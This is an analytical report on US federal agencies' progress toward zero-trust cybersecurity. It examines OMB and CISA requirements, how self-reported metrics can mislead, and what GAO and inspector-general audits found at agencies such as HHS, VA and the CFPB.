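| EL0, Not Effective | None | The agency or any of its components lacks some of the most critical logs |
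| EL1, Basic | 27 August 2022 | Logs of criticality 0, with consistent timestamps and protection against tampering |
| EL2, Intermediate | 27 February 2023 | Logs of criticality 1 and 2 as well |
| EL3, Advanced | 27 August 2023 | All logs, with automated responses and monitoring of users' behavior |

The name "Basic" was misleading because Criticality 0 included records of logins, account changes, firewalls, remote connections, operating systems and cloud services. One failing component put a whole department at EL0, however good its other records were. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in storage they could search quickly and another 18 months in cheaper storage.

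Some old systems do not record the required events, and others record them in formats that a central analysis tool cannot read without conversion. The volume of data is a burden even for new systems.

### What the strategy left for later

OMB described its goal as a "shared baseline of early zero trust maturity" and called the strategy a starting point. An agency that met every requirement could therefore still have an undivided network, mainframes without detection tools and fixed permissions in its older programs. For fiscal 2026 budgets, OMB told agencies to keep moving toward full maturity and to prioritize modernizing systems that could not yet use modern protections, according to GovWin's *OMB's Cybersecurity Priorities for Agency FY 2026 Budgets*.

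Funding also came late. Agencies had to cover the first two years from existing budgets or find money elsewhere. OMB asked them for a budget estimate only for fiscal 2024, which began 20 months after the strategy's release and 12 months before its deadline. The Technology Modernization Fund could cover little of the shortfall. Three of its six projects with "zero trust" in their names started before the strategy, and the other three received about $30 million in total.

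### Changes since January 2025

Biden issued a second order, Executive Order 14144, in January 2025, and its text describes it as building on the 2021 order (Federal Register, 2025). President Trump amended it on 6 June 2025. His changes, set out in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, removed one whole section of the January order and parts of others. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*, the changes sharply reduced the demands on vendors but kept important standards for agencies.

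Trump left the zero-trust and cloud provisions of the 2021 order unchanged, MeriTalk reported. But his June order told OMB to revise Circular A-130, its basic policy on managing federal IT, within three years, according to Biometric Update's *Trump directive rewrites cybersecurity policy, strips digital ID framework*. OMB could use that revision to change its approach to zero trust.

OMB has already withdrawn two other policies that grew out of the 2021 order. On 23 January 2026, OMB director Vought (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind the suppliers' attestation form in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of components, and must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware.

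Vought's criticism of the form was reasonable, because a supplier that does not know its product contains malicious code can sign in good faith. But the form also committed suppliers to practices that make such tampering harder, and it spared each agency from working out its own requirements. Small agencies with few security staff will probably find that work hardest.

Memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), then replaced the logging rules in M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. Vought argued that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reported that the data had become expensive to store and hard to analyze, and that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top tier.

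The new minimum is six months of searchable logs, which agencies must be able to retrieve for a year. The OPM breach shows what the shorter period could cost:

| Event at OPM | Time until OPM noticed | 2021 rule (30 months in all) | 2026 minimum (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known access, July 2012 | About 20 months | Logs still available | Logs may be gone |
| X2's login, 7 May 2014 | 343 days | Logs still searchable | Logs retrievable for another 22 days |

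Keeping logs for a long time helps only if the system recorded the right events, and OPM had recorded too little. Agencies may also keep logs longer than the minimum. Still, the new rule does more to help agencies detect attacks quickly than to reconstruct slow ones.

M-26-14 is also inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but level 3 of its new scale, the highest that agencies must reach, requires only three. In other respects it improves on the old rules. Agencies will report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one weak component will no longer hide progress elsewhere.

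The new deadlines run from the date CISA publishes a technical guide, which was due by 20 August 2026. If CISA published it that day, agencies have until 18 December 2026 to reach level 1 and until 6 July 2027 to reach level 3. But the old rules lapsed immediately, and an analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm that might do before the replacement was fully in place.

In a June 2026 memorandum, OMB told agencies to plan and carry out a phased move to encryption that future quantum computers should be unable to break (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). Programs with older encryption built in will need yet another change. An August memorandum, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), made Login.gov the standard sign-in for the public. Agencies remain responsible for their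 own staff's logins.

### The Defense Department's target and the new guides

The Defense Department follows a separate schedule. Its November 2022 zero-trust strategy set a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, for reaching what the department calls the target level. The department has divided the work into 152 activities, 91 for the target level and 61 for a later, advanced level, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation*.

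In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect military and intelligence systems, issued guidelines that group the 91 target activities into phases. Phase One contains 36 and Phase Two 41, leaving 14 for an initial Discovery phase, when an organization finds out what it has. Starting with discovery suits old networks, where missing inventories have caused much trouble. The NSA has yet to issue guidelines for the advanced level.

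Esser testified that OPM owned good tools that it was not using fully, which suggests that agencies can gain from using their existing tools better. An executive at Rubrik, a company that sells security tools, told FedTech that agencies gain nothing by trying to meet the goals with the tools they already have.

CISA's July 2026 guide for civilian agencies, "The Journey to Zero Trust", offers advice and sets no new deadline. Bordoloi reports that it should help agencies move past an older version of the Trusted Internet Connections program, under which they sent their internet traffic through a limited number of guarded gateways. The guide points them to cloud services that apply security checks wherever a user connects.

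### Which duties still bind

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zero-trust plans, multifactor login, encryption and endpoint detection (Executive Order 14028) | In force |
| Goals in the five pillars (M-22-09) | Apparently in force, with the deadline past |
| Logging tiers (M-21-31) | Rescinded in May 2026 and replaced by M-26-14 |
| Standard attestations from software suppliers | Optional since January 2026 |
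| Inventory of software and hardware | In force |
| Move to quantum-resistant encryption (M-26-15) | In force, in phases |
| Target level for the Defense Department | Due by 30 September 2027 |
| CISA's 2026 guide and the NSA's guidelines | Advice on how to do the work |

The evidence on whether M-22-09 is still in effect is indirect. No title on OMB's list of memoranda from January 2025 to 24 June 2026 suggests a replacement, and M-26-14 still directs CISA to align its logging guide with the zero-trust model. More than two years after the strategy's deadline, GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (18 November 2026) recommended that HHS write a department-wide zero-trust plan that incorporates OMB's guidance.

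## The progress that agencies reported

OMB tracks agencies' progress largely through figures the agencies supply. Since 2011, the agencies have published some of these figures every quarter, including the share of users who log in with a smart card or an equally strong method. That share rose quickly in the summer of 2015, just after OPM disclosed its breach.

### The Cybersecurity Sprint of 2015

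In June 2015, OMB launched a 30-day Cybersecurity Sprint. Scott wrote in the White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* that agencies had to patch critical weaknesses immediately and speed up the use of strong logins. They also had to limit the number of *privileged users*, people such as administrators who can reach the sensitive parts of a network.

The table shows the percentage of users with strong logins, mostly as reported in FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015).

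| Group | April 2015 | July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All users at civilian agencies | 42 | 72 |
| Privileged users at civilian agencies | 33 | 75 |
| General Services Administration | 94 | 99 |
| OPM | 42 | 97 |
| Interior | 43 | 89 |
| Veterans Affairs | 10 | 81 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0 | 78 |

Fourteen large civilian agencies passed Scott's goal of 75 percent, and ten missed it. NASA and the Labor Department were among the ten, although both had improved a lot. The Education and Energy departments reported lower percentages in July than in April. Scott left the Defense Department out of the totals because its size could have shifted them.

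Some of the gain may have come before the Sprint, since the starting figures date from April. But The Hill reported a 20 percent increase in multifactor login among privileged users within the Sprint's first ten days. The improvement lasted, and by 16 November the share of all users using multifactor login had reached 81 percent, according to OMB's *Annual Report*.

Scott did not explain why logins could change so fast, but agencies had probably already done the slow work of issuing cards and equipping computers to read them. OMB's original deadline for smart-card logins had passed more than three years earlier, and in 2014 most of OPM's workstations already required a card. Where that work was done, an administrator could change a setting to stop accepting passwords at the edge of the network, without altering the old programs behind it. Requiring a card at each application, as OMB did in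 2022, is much harder.

The order to limit privileged users may also have raised the percentage. Suppose 33 of an agency's 100 privileged users log in with a card. If the agency removes special access from 56 of the other 67, then 33 of the remaining 44 use a card, or 75 percent, though nobody has changed how they log in. That would still improve security, because an intruder would have fewer powerful accounts to steal, but it would not mean that more people had started using cards, as the higher percentage seems to suggest.

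OPM's 97 percent also needs careful reading, because it does not show whether an intruder already inside the network would by then have needed a card to open the personnel files. None of OPM's major applications had required a card in 2014. The Sprint counted users rather than workstations, which may be why OPM started at only 42 percent although most of its workstations already required a card.

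Stolen passwords can still work at an agency where a very high percentage of staff must use a card. If an intruder tricks 100 randomly chosen employees into giving up their passwords, about 58 of the passwords will work at an agency where 42 percent of staff must use a card. At 97 percent, only about three will work, but the chance that at least one does is still 95 percent (1 – 0.97¹⁰⁰). The intruder then has far fewer accounts to choose from, and each is less likely to lead to anything valuable, although X2 got into OPM with one contractor's credential.

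### What the 2024 percentages counted

In September 2024, shortly before the deadline for the zero-trust strategy, Federal Chief Information Officer Clare Martorana told a conference in Washington that the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range". She added that the government-wide completion rate had risen from 81 to 87 percent. MeriTalk noted that she did not define exactly what these percentages measured. According to FedScoop's *Federal CIO says agencies are nearing completion of zero-trust implementation*, the high-90s figure referred to the "basic elements" of zero trust.

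The 81 and 87 percent figures probably came from OMB's yearly FISMA reports to Congress. OMB scores 23 of the 24 largest agencies out of 100, leaving out Defense, which reports separately on a classified scorecard. The average score was 81 in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022* (2023) and 87 in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023*. The matching numbers are the only evidence for this, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

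If Martorana was quoting those averages, they described neither the whole government nor completion of the zero-trust strategy. They left out every small agency, and the newer one was a year old. They also measured security more broadly, in five parts:

| Part | Maximum points | Examples of what OMB considered |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | 15 | Security assessments and authorizations |
| Protect | 40 | Multifactor login, encryption and a process for patching the worst weaknesses first |
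| Detect | 15 | Penetration tests and a policy that lets outsiders report flaws |
| Respond | 15 | Tests of incident response and the choice of an endpoint detection tool |
| Recover | 15 | A continuity plan and tests of contingency plans for high-value assets |

An agency could lose a quarter of the points for Protect and still score 90. It could also earn points for a tool it had chosen but not yet installed everywhere. OMB's descriptions of the five parts do not include dividing the network into segments, which is the main defense against lateral movement.

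Chris DeRusha, then the federal chief information security officer, told a House subcommittee that the published metrics were a "representative sample" of where officials had focused in carrying out the 2021 order, ExecutiveGov (2022) reported. Such a sample tends to show more progress than one covering everything agencies still had to do. OMB also changed how it selected the metrics and collected the data in fiscal 2023, so some of the six-point rise may come from different questions.

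The claim about the "high 90 percent range" does not fit these scores at all.

| OMB scorecard | 90 to 100 | 80 to 89 | 70 to 79 | 60 to 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 1 agency | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Last edition under Biden | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Martorana's office published a lower figure three months after the speech. OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) states that 52 percent of the largest agencies had achieved more than 90 percent of the 2021 order's milestones. That works out to 12 of 23 agencies.

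Martorana may have had a shorter list of tasks in mind, as the phrase "basic elements" implies. Even then, it is unclear how Defense, one of the 24, could have been included. By the end of 2024 it reported finishing 14 percent of the activities for its own zero-trust target, according to KPMG's *Move to NIST Rev. 5 now for a more secure government organization* (2025). Because Defense had a different list and a 2027 deadline, that percentage does not necessarily mean it was far behind the civilian agencies.

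### Which measures rose and which stalled

Figures for individual measures are more useful than the total score. The results in the table come from the *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States*, which has data up to the first quarter of fiscal 2024. The report was published by the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy.

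| Measure at large civilian agencies | Reported result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection | Covered 92 percent of machines on average | Machines that agencies did not know they had |
| Phishing-resistant login | Rose by at least 20 percent at ten agencies | The level reached |
| Encryption | Rose by more than 10 percent at several agencies | The level reached |
| Advanced logging | Five agencies had it on all their high-value assets | How close the others were |

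Endpoint detection spread quickly, according to OMB's annual reports. At the end of fiscal 2022, 48 agencies of all sizes either used a tool that CISA had deployed or attested that they covered more than 80 percent of their known machines. A year later, 76 agencies had reached at least 80 percent, 36 of them with CISA's help. The 2022 definition was looser, so the change in definition does not explain the growth.

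CISA used funds from the American Rescue Plan Act to buy tools for 54 agencies. By the end of fiscal 2023, it had bought 1.2 million licenses and deployed more than 750,000. This funding and central purchasing probably explain the progress that agencies reported with these tools. Agencies can also install them on most modern machines without rebuilding anything.

The figure is weak because it covers only "known" machines. If an agency lists 10,000 machines and protects 9,200, it reports 92 percent. If it has overlooked another 2,000 unprotected machines, the true share is about 77 percent. An agency with a poor inventory can therefore look better than one that has searched its network thoroughly.

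The figures for logins and encryption show the size of the change but not where agencies ended up. An agency that went from 10 to 30 percent and one that went from 75 to 95 percent would both have gained 20 points, but the first would still have most of its systems unprotected. The reported "20 percent" also may not mean percentage points. In 2015, Scott called the rise from 42 to 72 percent an increase of 30 percent, but it was an increase of 30 points, or 71 percent in relative terms.

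Agencies were behind on logging. In the first quarter of fiscal 2024, after the deadline for the top logging tier had passed, only five large civilian agencies had advanced logging on all their high-value assets.

OMB's reports also contain results that agencies did not produce themselves. CISA's specialists visit a few dozen high-value assets each year and look for flaws:

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Findings | Findings per assessment |
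|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 349 | 9.4 |
| 2022 | 48 | 433 | 9.0 |
| 2021 | 46 | 263 | 5.7 |

The specialists may have visited worse systems or looked harder after 2021, so the increase does not prove that security declined. The kinds of flaws they found are more informative. In fiscal 2022, every agency reported having a process to patch the most severe weaknesses first, but patching was the most common problem CISA found that year, as it was in the years before and after. An agency can truthfully report that it has a process while some of its most valuable systems still lack patches.

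Software that its maker no longer supported ranked second among the findings in both 2022 and 2023. It had not been in the top five since 2017. OMB responded by requiring agencies to report how much of this software they used.

Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, said in March 2023 that the department could "hit zero trust out of the park" on a completely new network but was operating with a lot of legacy technology, MeriTalk reported. DeRusha said that officials would try over the next decade to modernize systems that could not support zero trust, and that agencies should not be running systems that could never do so. OMB's deadline was then about 18 months away, so he evidently did not expect the work to be finished by then.

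### How a completion score misleads

A completion score usually counts every task equally. For example, an agency might have ten security tasks. Nine are fairly simple, such as installing detection tools or dropping old password rules, and the tenth is to separate its most sensitive database from the rest of the network. Completing all ten would reduce the expected harm from intrusions, but each simple task might provide only 5 percent of that reduction, and separating the database the other 55 percent.

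| | Tasks finished | Completion score | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | All nine simple tasks | 90 percent | 45 percent |
| Agency B | The separation and three simple tasks | 40 percent | 70 percent |

Agency A scores more than twice as high but is less protected. These weights are invented, and nobody knows the real ones precisely. But counting every task equally also assigns weights, and at OPM a new password rule would have counted as much as isolating 21.5 million background files.

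The score is also a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take. If each simple task takes a month and the separation takes three years, an agency that does the simple tasks first, one at a time, reaches 90 percent after nine months and stays there for the next three years. Its early pace would have suggested that it would finish in the tenth month.

Agencies have good reasons to do simple tasks first. These tasks reduce some risk quickly, and staff may need a complete inventory before they can safely divide a network. But it is a mistake to read the score as the fraction of risk removed. OMB could make that mistake less likely by publishing the unfinished tasks and the systems they affect beside each score, although it would have to withhold details that could help an attacker.

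Exceptions can distort a score in a similar way. If an agency excuses its mainframes from a requirement and leaves them out of the count, it can report 100 percent. *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) listed better ways to record agencies' use of waivers and exceptions among the work planned for that year.

### Incentives and better uses of the figures

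Agencies have reasons to want high scores. In 2022, Congress added a category for cybersecurity progress to its regular scorecard on federal IT. ExecutiveGov reported that only the General Services Administration reached 90 percent in that category, and that Interior came last at 68 percent. OMB also uses the budget process to check whether agencies are following its security priorities.

Publicity matters because the government has few other ways to put pressure on agencies. CISA cannot compel them to carry out its directives, and more than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed one of its cloud-security deadlines (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). A public grade can get the attention of an agency's leaders, but it also encourages them to choose the work that earns points soonest, even if they report their progress honestly.

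The White House also has an interest in reporting progress. In the administration's last full month, Martorana's office published a report on its own achievements. In 2015, Scott announced the Sprint's results and, in the same article, asked Congress for $14 billion for cybersecurity. Officials who want money have to show progress while arguing that much remains to be done, which may limit how much they exaggerate.

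Self-reported figures are most reliable when they are unflattering, because agencies had little reason to invent poor logging or, at Education and Energy, a fall in the use of strong authentication during a highly publicized campaign. The figures are also useful for tracking where a simple, countable measure is spreading, provided its definition stays the same.

Counts of security incidents are much harder to interpret. Agencies reported 32,211 in fiscal 2023, up 9.9 percent from the year before, and cited better detection as one of the main reasons. They may well be right, but then a future fall could mean either fewer attacks or poorer detection. OMB also corrected the fiscal 2022 total after publishing it, from 30,659 to 29,319.

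Automatic counts can replace some of the figures that agencies enter by hand. CISA's monitoring program began reporting certain measures directly in fiscal 2023, which reduced human error. For fiscal 2025, Young told CISA to automatically count the machines running endpoint detection and compare the result with the agencies' manual counts. The stated purpose was to improve the automatic count so that agencies could eventually stop reporting by hand, but a large difference would also reveal an inaccurate manual count. Neither method will find a machine that is missing from the agency's list and that CISA's tools cannot detect.

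Ratings by inspectors general provide a check on the scores as a whole. Between fiscal 2022 and 2023, the number of large agencies scoring above 90 on OMB's scale rose from one to 12, but the number whose security programs the inspectors general rated effective stayed at eight.

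## What independent auditors found

In fiscal 2021, inspectors general rated the security programs of 18 of 23 large civilian agencies "not effective", according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. The number fell to 15 the next year and then stopped falling. These ratings cover everything from staff training to disaster recovery, so they are a poor guide to progress on zero trust. GAO examined zero trust directly in 2026, about two years after OMB's deadline.

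### GAO's review of zero-trust plans

GAO compared the zero-trust plans that 22 large civilian agencies had in August 2026 with guidance from OMB and NIST. Bracken reports that 20 agencies had fully developed plans. NASA only partly met the planning requirements. HHS had no central plan, and its officials told GAO that they were instead tracking progress across "a multitude of component agencies" in a large, federated department.

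Only five agencies had also addressed all the other guidance that GAO checked: the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs (VA), the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

One test was whether an agency had recorded the zero-trust maturity of all its high-value assets and high-impact systems, the ones whose failure would do severe damage. Thirteen agencies had, six had in part, and three had not. At least eight agencies therefore passed this test but failed another.

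GAO made 40 recommendations to the other 17 agencies. Thirteen agencies agreed, while the Small Business Administration (SBA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Agriculture and Interior took no position. The open recommendations listed on GAO's *Information Security* web page include examples of what was missing. Agriculture still has to record the maturity of its most important systems and finish identifying the "actors" on its network, meaning the people and programs that ask for access. Commerce has to record maturity too, plan how to extend zero trust further, and document the process and who is responsible for what.

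Some of these gaps are more serious than others. An agency cannot write sound access rules for accounts it does not know about, but leaving responsibilities unwritten may do no harm if everyone involved knows who is in charge.

GAO judged planning documents, not working defenses, so the headline on Bracken's article, that just five agencies "have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures", overstates what GAO found. GAO did not report testing whether an agency's systems would reject a stolen password or stop an intruder from moving between servers. An agency could satisfy every item on GAO's list with most of its network still undivided, or have strong defenses despite an incomplete plan.

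GAO contributed to this confusion by writing on its summary page that the remaining agencies "are at a higher risk of cyberattacks". Its fuller explanation is more cautious. There, GAO wrote that managers who lack information about their systems may not be able to put staff and money where they are needed. That is plausible, especially for the nine agencies that had not fully recorded the maturity of their most important systems, but GAO did not measure the risk.

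GAO (2022) found that the Secret Service had written its four-milestone zero-trust plan before the federal guidance came out and had not updated it since.

Agencies did even worse in a similar review of their preparations for quantum computers. GAO audited 24 agencies and found that none had fully addressed the practices it selected, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). The poor result is unsurprising, since the review came out in October 2026, only four months after OMB told agencies to plan a phased move to new encryption.

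### Monitoring tools, cloud services and Defense programs

In 2025, GAO surveyed 23 civilian agencies about CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which dates from 2012. Officials at 22 said the program had helped reduce known weaknesses and insecure settings, but officials at 21 said their agencies had not fully implemented its tools for network security and data protection.

OPM was weakest against X2 in those areas. The agencies supplied the answers themselves, but officials had little reason to overstate how much work was unfinished.

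The program was also meant to save agencies from compiling security figures by hand. Officials at four agencies said it had helped automate their FISMA reports, while officials at seven said staff had to correct errors in its data manually. OMB hopes to rely more on automatic counts, but this will not be much of an improvement until CISA and the agencies fix those errors.

Agencies were also behind on logging. Federal News Network reported that 20 agencies missed the deadline for the top logging tier, so only three of the 23 met it.

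Moving a system to a commercial cloud frees an agency from old hardware, but the agency still has to monitor the system. In June 2026, GAO reported on two cloud systems at each of four agencies. It checked three practices: continuous monitoring, incident response and recovery, and contract terms that set performance standards for the provider. Each agency's results in the table are inferred from GAO's recommendations.

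| Agency | Systems with all three practices in place | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Two of two | 0 |
| State | One of two | 2 |
| Veterans Affairs | None of two | 5 |
| Small Business Administration | None of two | 5 |

Only three of the eight systems had full continuous monitoring. GAO found that most of the agencies had written and carried out a monitoring plan but did not always review their cloud provider's reports. VA also had to start collecting and reviewing audit logs for both of its systems.

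Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, and GAO chose the agencies partly because they used many cloud services. Still, Transportation and VA had results at opposite ends of the range, even though both were among the five agencies with complete zero-trust paperwork.

The Defense Department has until September 2027 to reach its own zero-trust target. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers 24 of the department's business programs, on which it planned to spend $10.9 billion over three years. As of March 2025, four had no plan to implement zero trust by the deadline, and two had no approved cybersecurity strategy. GAO's summary table lists the other 20 as "implementing" zero trust, but the report's text shows only that they had plans.

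Seven of the 24 programs had reported schedule delays since January 2023, with a median delay of 15 months. The department had 30 months left before its deadline, so another delay of that length would use up half the remaining time. Outsiders may also find these programs harder to follow, because OMB announced in early 2026 that it was phasing out the public dashboard where GAO got its spending and performance data.

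### Ratings for fiscal 2025

Inspectors general, or the firms they hire, examine individual systems as well as plans. The table gives recent ratings, with OPM's for comparison.

| Agency | Rating for fiscal 2025 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | Level 4 | Gaps in preventing data loss, supply-chain controls and training |
| Federal Reserve Board | Level 3 | Fell from level 4 |
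| Housing and Urban Development | Level 3 | 3.13 on the core metrics |
| Health and Human Services | Not effective | Level 3 on core metrics, level 1 on supplemental ones |
| Small Business Administration | Equivalent to level 2 | Below the baseline in nine of ten domains |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Level 2 | Fell from level 4 |
| OPM | Level 2 | Fell from level 3 |

EPA OIG gave a level 4 rating, which shows that a good result was still possible under the revised metrics. FedScoop quotes the SBA inspector general's finding that the agency had defined policies but not consistently implemented them, which matches the definition of level 2.

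Scores fell at three of the seven agencies in a single year. Some of the decline may come from the metric changes that also affected OPM's score. The seven agencies are also not a random sample.

HHS received its sixth "Not Effective" rating in a row. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined five of the department's divisions and five systems in each. Its report for HHS OIG shows which weaknesses were common:

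| Weakness | Divisions affected, out of five |
|---|---|
| No complete inventory of data | 4 |
| No proof that staff had tracked and fixed all sampled serious flaws within 30 days | 4 |
| No common secure settings for all systems | 2 |
| No complete inventory of systems | 1 |
| Phishing-resistant login not required | 1 |
| Federal logging rules not fully implemented | 1 |

The pattern resembles OPM's. Auditors reported no failure to require strong logins in four of the five divisions, but almost all the divisions had trouble keeping track of data and fixing flaws on time. One division could not determine which of its systems held personal information or faced the public.

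Ernst & Young also found that HHS had no formal zero-trust strategy and had not told its divisions how to organize data to support one. GAO criticized the same gap eight months later. HHS explained that it tracks the work across its components, but this is less convincing because those components lack the inventories that such tracking requires.

HHS rejected three of the ten recommendations. It said it already had the necessary policies on access for privileged users and that its difficulties there reflected "execution variability". That description is close to the definition of level 2, the level the auditors gave HHS for identity and access management.

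HHS objected more strongly to another recommendation. The auditors wanted it to make sure that its divisions analyzed which operations they would need to restore first after a failure. One division had not done this analysis at all. HHS answered that each division is responsible for the analysis under the department's "federated operating model". The auditors agreed but said the department still had to check that the divisions did the work.

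### The consumer bureau after its contractors left

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had the sharpest fall. About 65 people supported its security program at the start of 2025, and roughly two-thirds of them were contractors, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program* (2025). In February 2025, the contracts for testing security controls, monitoring systems and managing the program ended or lost their funding. By the end of the month, only about a quarter of the people who remained were contractors.

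These proportions imply about 22 employees and 43 contractors at the start. Even if no employees had left by the end of February, the team would have shrunk to about 29 people, less than half its earlier size. The chief risk officer and others who managed risk across the bureau left in March, and nobody replaced them.

The bureau's monitoring program was not operating during much of the audit, which ran from April to October 2025. It also stopped its wider risk management program and no longer maintained its register of cybersecurity risks.

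Staff losses explain the missing authorizations less well. The auditors found 35 systems without a current authorization. Fourteen had expired authorizations, and the other 21 had never gone through the process. For those 21, officials had signed memorandums accepting the risk without a documented analysis. They signed 19 of the memorandums before February 2025, so the loss of contractors that month cannot have caused them.

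The bureau objected that the inspector general had never questioned this practice. The inspector general replied that it had raised concerns in 2024 about the memorandum for one evidence management system. If most of the memorandums were already in place during the 2024 audit, the bureau's level 4 rating that year was probably too high, and its security fell by less than two levels.

Old software was another longstanding problem. In May 2024 the auditors warned the bureau about a product whose maker would stop supporting it that year. The bureau was still using the product in 2025, mainly because the bureau had been slow to modernize or retire the applications that depended on it.

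Christopher Chilbert, the CFPB's chief information officer, accepted all six new recommendations but defended the bureau's "robust cybersecurity posture". He pointed out that it had no major security incidents in 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB's cybersecurity program 'no longer effective:' OIG says*. That is weaker evidence because the bureau did not monitor its systems normally all year. He also argued that many of the systems were low-risk and held no bureau data. The auditors agreed that some were, but the bureau itself classified most of them as moderate-risk.

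The same inspector general oversees the Federal Reserve Board, and Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the Board's Information Security Program* (2025) lowered the Board from level 4 to level 3. The new metrics may therefore explain part of the CFPB's decline too.

### Veterans Affairs disputes its audit

VA satisfied GAO's review of zero-trust plans, but its own auditors have found similar security problems for years. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) makes 19 recommendations, 17 of them carried over from the previous year. VA had done enough to close six others, partly by improving how it monitors the security of contractors' systems.

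The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen tested 24 major applications and support systems hosted at 11 facilities and in VA's cloud. VA OIG recommended that the department keep accurate inventories of software and devices, turn on audit logs for all critical systems, and promptly disable the accounts of people who leave. It also recommended that VA isolate vulnerable medical devices from the general network and give its security scanners the logins they need to examine machines properly. OPM's auditors had found the same problem with OPM's scanners in 2014.

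These findings matter for zero trust because a policy engine cannot reliably evaluate a device that is missing from the inventory, and an intruder can use an account that stays open after its owner leaves. VA's results are consistent with GAO's, since a department can have a good plan that it has not finished carrying out. VA may also have improved between the end of fiscal 2025 and August 2026, when GAO assessed its plan.

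VA rejected all 19 recommendations. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence signed a response calling the audit "a snapshot in time" that did not fully account for protections already in place, MeriTalk reported. The department said it did not oppose further improvement but believed it had already started or finished many of the recommended actions, according to FedScoop. It said it had deployed tools to analyze logs automatically and had cut the number of remediation plans more than a year old by 93 percent.

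The point about timing is fair, because the audit came out in July 2026, nearly ten months after the fiscal year ended. But having started the work is not a reason to reject a recommendation to finish it. CliftonLarsonAllen had also reported inconsistent security across the department in 2019, so the problems it found were not limited to one year. The 93 percent figure does not show how many of those plans VA closed by fixing the weakness.

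Other auditors' findings also weaken the objection. A 2022 law required VA to obtain an independent security assessment. GAO reported in December 2025 that the department had made progress on the assessment's findings but had not fixed two high-risk weaknesses within the 60 days its own policy allows. In GAO's cloud audit, VA agreed to collect and review audit logs for two systems. A month after that audit was published, VA rejected its inspector general's broader recommendation to turn on logs for all critical systems.

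### DOGE's access to agency systems

GAO could not check how some agencies, including VA, handled DOGE. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and IT systems. Such broad access is hard to reconcile with least privilege, but agencies still had to enforce their security rules on anyone they gave access.

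The Government Accountability Office (GAO) spent 18 months examining the access that Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) teams had to systems at six agencies. Four of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Education Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that their DOGE teams had access to a total of more than 23 systems. These systems handled contracts, grants, personnel and finances, and contained sensitive personal information. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concludes that the agencies did not supply enough information to establish the extent of this access.

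SBA and VA did not tell GAO which systems their DOGE teams could use. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reported that they did not engage with the audit at all. The CFPB, the Education Department and the SEC gave GAO only limited documents on whether DOGE's members had followed security rules.

GAO lacked the evidence to determine whether anyone at these six agencies had stolen or misused data. An outsider cannot tell whether an agency failed to keep a proper record of who had access to which data, which would be a security failure, or had a record and withheld it, which would be a failure of oversight.

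GAO could establish more in two earlier audits, for which it had better records. At the National Labor Relations Board, a DOGE team asked for access to personnel systems, but GAO found no evidence that its members used any of them between April and July 2025. GAO found worse problems at the Treasury Department, where a DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems from 20 January to 11 April 2025. The bureau that runs those systems had not fully implemented the controls needed for such users, and GAO linked these gaps to an instance in which a team member failed to secure information properly.

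GAO made six recommendations to that bureau in April 2026, and the bureau had implemented none of them by September. GAO is preparing a second report on DOGE's access at Treasury.

### Why agencies are behind

The officials GAO interviewed for its zero-trust review mentioned limited staff and money. Other audits cite missing inventories, federated departments, unclear guidance and old systems. Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others.

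Incomplete inventories are the most widely documented problem. Auditors found them at HHS, VA and the CFPB, as they had at OPM in 2014, and some of GAO's zero-trust recommendations concern the same gap. They can cause delay because an agency cannot protect, patch or classify what it does not know it has. But a poor inventory can also result from other problems. The CFPB's auditors asked for a complete software inventory in 2022, and the bureau was still working on it in 2025, after losing many of the people who could have helped.

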